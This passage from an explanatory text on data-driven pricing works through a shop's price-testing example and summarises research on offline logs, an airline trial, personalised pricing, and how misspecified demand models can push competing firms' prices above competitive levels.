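or four weeks in practice. This treats the forecast of 75 as exact. Allowing for sampling error in a line fitted to 150 weeks of data raises the answer to five. With the standard deviation of 20 used elsewhere in the example, the formula gives 14 weeks, and sampling error in the forecast makes this comparison almost useless. The shop would do better to compare revenue at 15 with its past revenue at 12, which would take about 31 weeks, or six if the standard deviation were 10.

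Suppose the standard deviation is 10 and the shop spends four weeks at each new price. Compared with keeping the price at 12, it gains 100 at 13 and 160 at 14, then loses 720 at 15. Returning to 14 would recover the net loss of 460 in about 12 weeks. Moving straight to 15 and staying there for a year would have lost 9,360.

The same test is much worse at confirming small improvements. Charging 13 earns only 25 a week more than charging 12, and even with a standard deviation of 10, the shop would need about four years to detect that gain reliably. A rule that required a statistically significant improvement before each step would keep the shop at 12. A more practical rule is to continue unless sales fall clearly short of the forecast, though the shop may then sometimes keep a slightly worse price.

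Small steps limit how long the shop charges a bad price before it finds out, but they do not guarantee small losses, because demand could collapse just above 12. The comparison assumes that nothing else changes during the test. If the shop tried 15 just as the season ended, it could blame the price for a fall in demand that would have happened anyway. Mixing weeks at the old and new prices in random order would protect against this, but the test would take longer.

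*Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 trial in which an airline widened its prices in roughly this way. The system set the extra charge for a premium seat. It used boosted trees and an optimiser that produced readable pricing rules, and did not use reinforcement learning. For each market, the team listed 10 to 25 permitted charges, based on historical prices and the airline's advice. They refitted the models every week and periodically added new charges to the list.

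Those new charges never appeared in the log, so importance weights were undefined and the team relied on the demand model alone. They adjusted implausible demand curves to fit elasticity ranges supplied by the airline's analysts. They also limited how often the system could recommend a price above or below the historical one. Such a limit restrains the overall direction of prices but not the size of any single change, which here depended on the list.

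For legal and ethical reasons, the airline could not randomly offer different prices to similar customers, so the team compared 12 test markets with a weighted mix of 30 others. They chose the weights so that the two groups' revenue moved together before the trial. Revenue per booking was 0.5 per cent higher in the first six weeks and 8.9 per cent higher in the next eleven. The paper gives an average of 6.9 per cent for the whole trial, although weighting those two figures by weeks gives 5.9.

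Drissi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater variety of prices, which they say helped the models learn how customers responded. This is plausible, but no group of markets kept the original list, so repeated refitting or a change in demand could also explain the improvement.

### What new prices add to an old log

Bu, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2019), in *Online Pricing with Offline Data*, work out how much a log helps a seller who can also keep experimenting. They assume that demand is linear, that stock is unlimited and that customers respond to prices as they did when the log was made. They also assume that the best price lies inside the allowed range and, in the main analysis, that past prices did not depend on earlier sales.

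The log has *n* records, and its prices have a standard deviation of *σ*. The distance between the average past price and the best price is *δ*, which the seller does not know. Over *T* further periods, the lowest total regret that a seller can guarantee grows in proportion to the smaller of

√*T* and *T* / (*nσ*² + min(*n*, *T*) × *δ*²)

apart from logarithmic factors. There is one exception, when past prices were widely spread and their average was already extremely close to the best price. The regret is then about *Tδ*², which is small because the seller can stay near that average.

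The first term in the denominator, *nσ*², is the information the log already contains about the slope of demand. The second term comes from combining old and new data. If the old prices averaged 10 and the seller now charges about 15, the difference in sales between the old and new prices reveals the slope, even if all the old prices were identical.

Other things being equal, regret is lower when past prices were further from the best one, because moving towards the best price then also produces informative data. If the firm has always charged the best price, it can confirm this only by trying other prices, and regret then grows like √*T* even if the log is infinitely long.

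The size of the log matters only over a certain range. Suppose a firm has charged a single price, well away from the best one, and will set prices for another 10,000 periods. Ignoring constants, the first 100 or so records do not improve the rate at which regret grows. Further records help until there are about 10,000. Beyond that, more records have little effect because the firm's new data become the limiting factor.

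For the shop, *nσ*² is 400. If demand were linear, 18 weeks at a price of 15 would add another 400, which is as much information about the slope as all 150 weeks in the log provide. Each new week would provide as much information as about nine average old ones, because 15 is so far from the average past price of 10.

Bu and colleagues propose an optimistic algorithm. In each period, it finds the most favourable demand line consistent with the data so far and charges the price that would earn the most on that line. This is the opposite of the pessimism recommended for a fixed log. Optimism is reasonable here because the seller can use the next period's sales to correct a mistake, while a seller who relies only on old data may never discover one.

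The shop should not adopt this algorithm unchanged. It starts by charging whichever end of the allowed range is further from the average past price, which for the shop is 40. Any manager could predict that nobody would buy at that price, so the shop would lose a week's revenue and learn little. The algorithm's guarantee also requires linear demand. Combining this kind of experimentation with a cap that rises in steps would make learning slower but the risks smaller.

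The loss from deliberate variation can be small compared with the gains it makes possible. The bidding researchers collected their training data by adding random noise to real bids, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. Rawat reports that this lowered performance by about half a per cent on a fraction of the traffic for two weeks. Even if the loss had affected all traffic, a lasting gain of 0.17 per cent would have made up for it in about six weeks.

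Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, ran a randomised pricing experiment, which supplied the price variation that an ordinary sales log usually lacks. They used the results to calculate new prices, then tested those prices in the field. They found that a better uniform price would raise profit by 55 per cent, and that charging different customers different prices would raise expected profit by a further 19 per cent.

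### Retraining on the policy's own sales

Refitting the simulator to each week's sales can sometimes correct the policy without formal experiments. Suppose the shop has 50 weeks of sales at each of its old prices, adds its four-week tests at 13, 14 and 15 to the log, and refits a straight line. The line's best price falls from 15 to about 14.1, where the shop earns about 1,100.

That result depends heavily on the length of the tests. If the shop had stayed at 15 for 50 weeks, the low sales there would have pulled the whole refitted line down and put the estimated best price at about 12.1. The extra data at 15 would make the shop overcorrect, because no straight line fits both parts of its demand curve. The shop would do better to compare the tested prices directly and charge 14.

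Retraining can also stop producing useful information, because sales at a single price cannot reveal the slope of demand. If the shop had estimated demand as 180 − 7.5*p* from a small log, it would charge 12 and sell exactly the 90 units it expected, so it would never learn from refitting that 14 was better.

Competitors create a further problem because their prices may change at the same time. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies several firms that each repeatedly fit a line to their own prices and sales, then charge the price that the line predicts is best. Each firm's model omits its competitors' prices. The benchmark is the Nash price, at which no firm could earn more by changing only its own price.

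Suppose two such firms have no costs, and each sells 100 − 10*p* + 4*q* units, where *p* is its own price and *q* is the other's. The Nash price is 6.25, and each firm earns about 391. If the two prices have tended to rise and fall together, each firm has lost fewer customers when its price rose than it would have lost by raising its price alone. When the prices are always equal, each firm's sales follow 100 − 6*p*, so each fits that line and charges 8.33. A single owner of both firms would also choose this price, at which each firm earns about 417.

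At 8.33, both firms sell the 50 units that their models predict, so comparing forecasts with sales would reveal no error. The models are wrong about what happens when only one firm changes its price. If one firm cut its price to 6.67, it would earn about 444, but its model predicts only 400. This error raises both firms' revenue at their customers' expense, whereas the shop's error reduced its revenue.

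Prices can become correlated even if firms first set them independently. In Baek and colleagues' model, each firm starts by setting random prices independently for a long period. They prove that prices end up above the Nash level if the firms' average starting prices are similar enough and are either all above that level or all below it. The firms then adjust their prices in the same direction, which creates the correlation that misleads them, and further refitting preserves it. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible combinations of starting prices meet this condition.

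When all firms start with the same average price and very little random variation, the eventual price can be calculated exactly. If the starting average is below the Nash price or above the joint monopoly price, firms end up at the joint monopoly price (8.33 in the example). If it is between the two, the price stays at the starting average.

The proofs assume linear demand, similar firms and very long periods of data. Baek and colleagues also ran simulations with varied products, non-linear demand and shorter periods, based on estimates of apartment demand in Greater Boston. Prices again often ended above the Nash level. Because the researchers set costs so that observed rents were the Nash prices, the simulations show what such software could do, not whether actual rents are too high.

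Live test results can also become outdated when competitors change their prices. The shop's sales fall sharply above 14 because a competitor charges about that much. If the competitor later raised its price to 16, the shop's test at 15 would no longer be a reliable guide. A firm should record competitors' prices during a test and repeat the test when those prices change.

Continued random price changes can also help. Baek and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers in which firms keep changing their prices at random in every period. In both, prices return to the Nash level unless the firms copy one another or their experiments are correlated. Independent changes let each firm see what happens when it moves its price alone.
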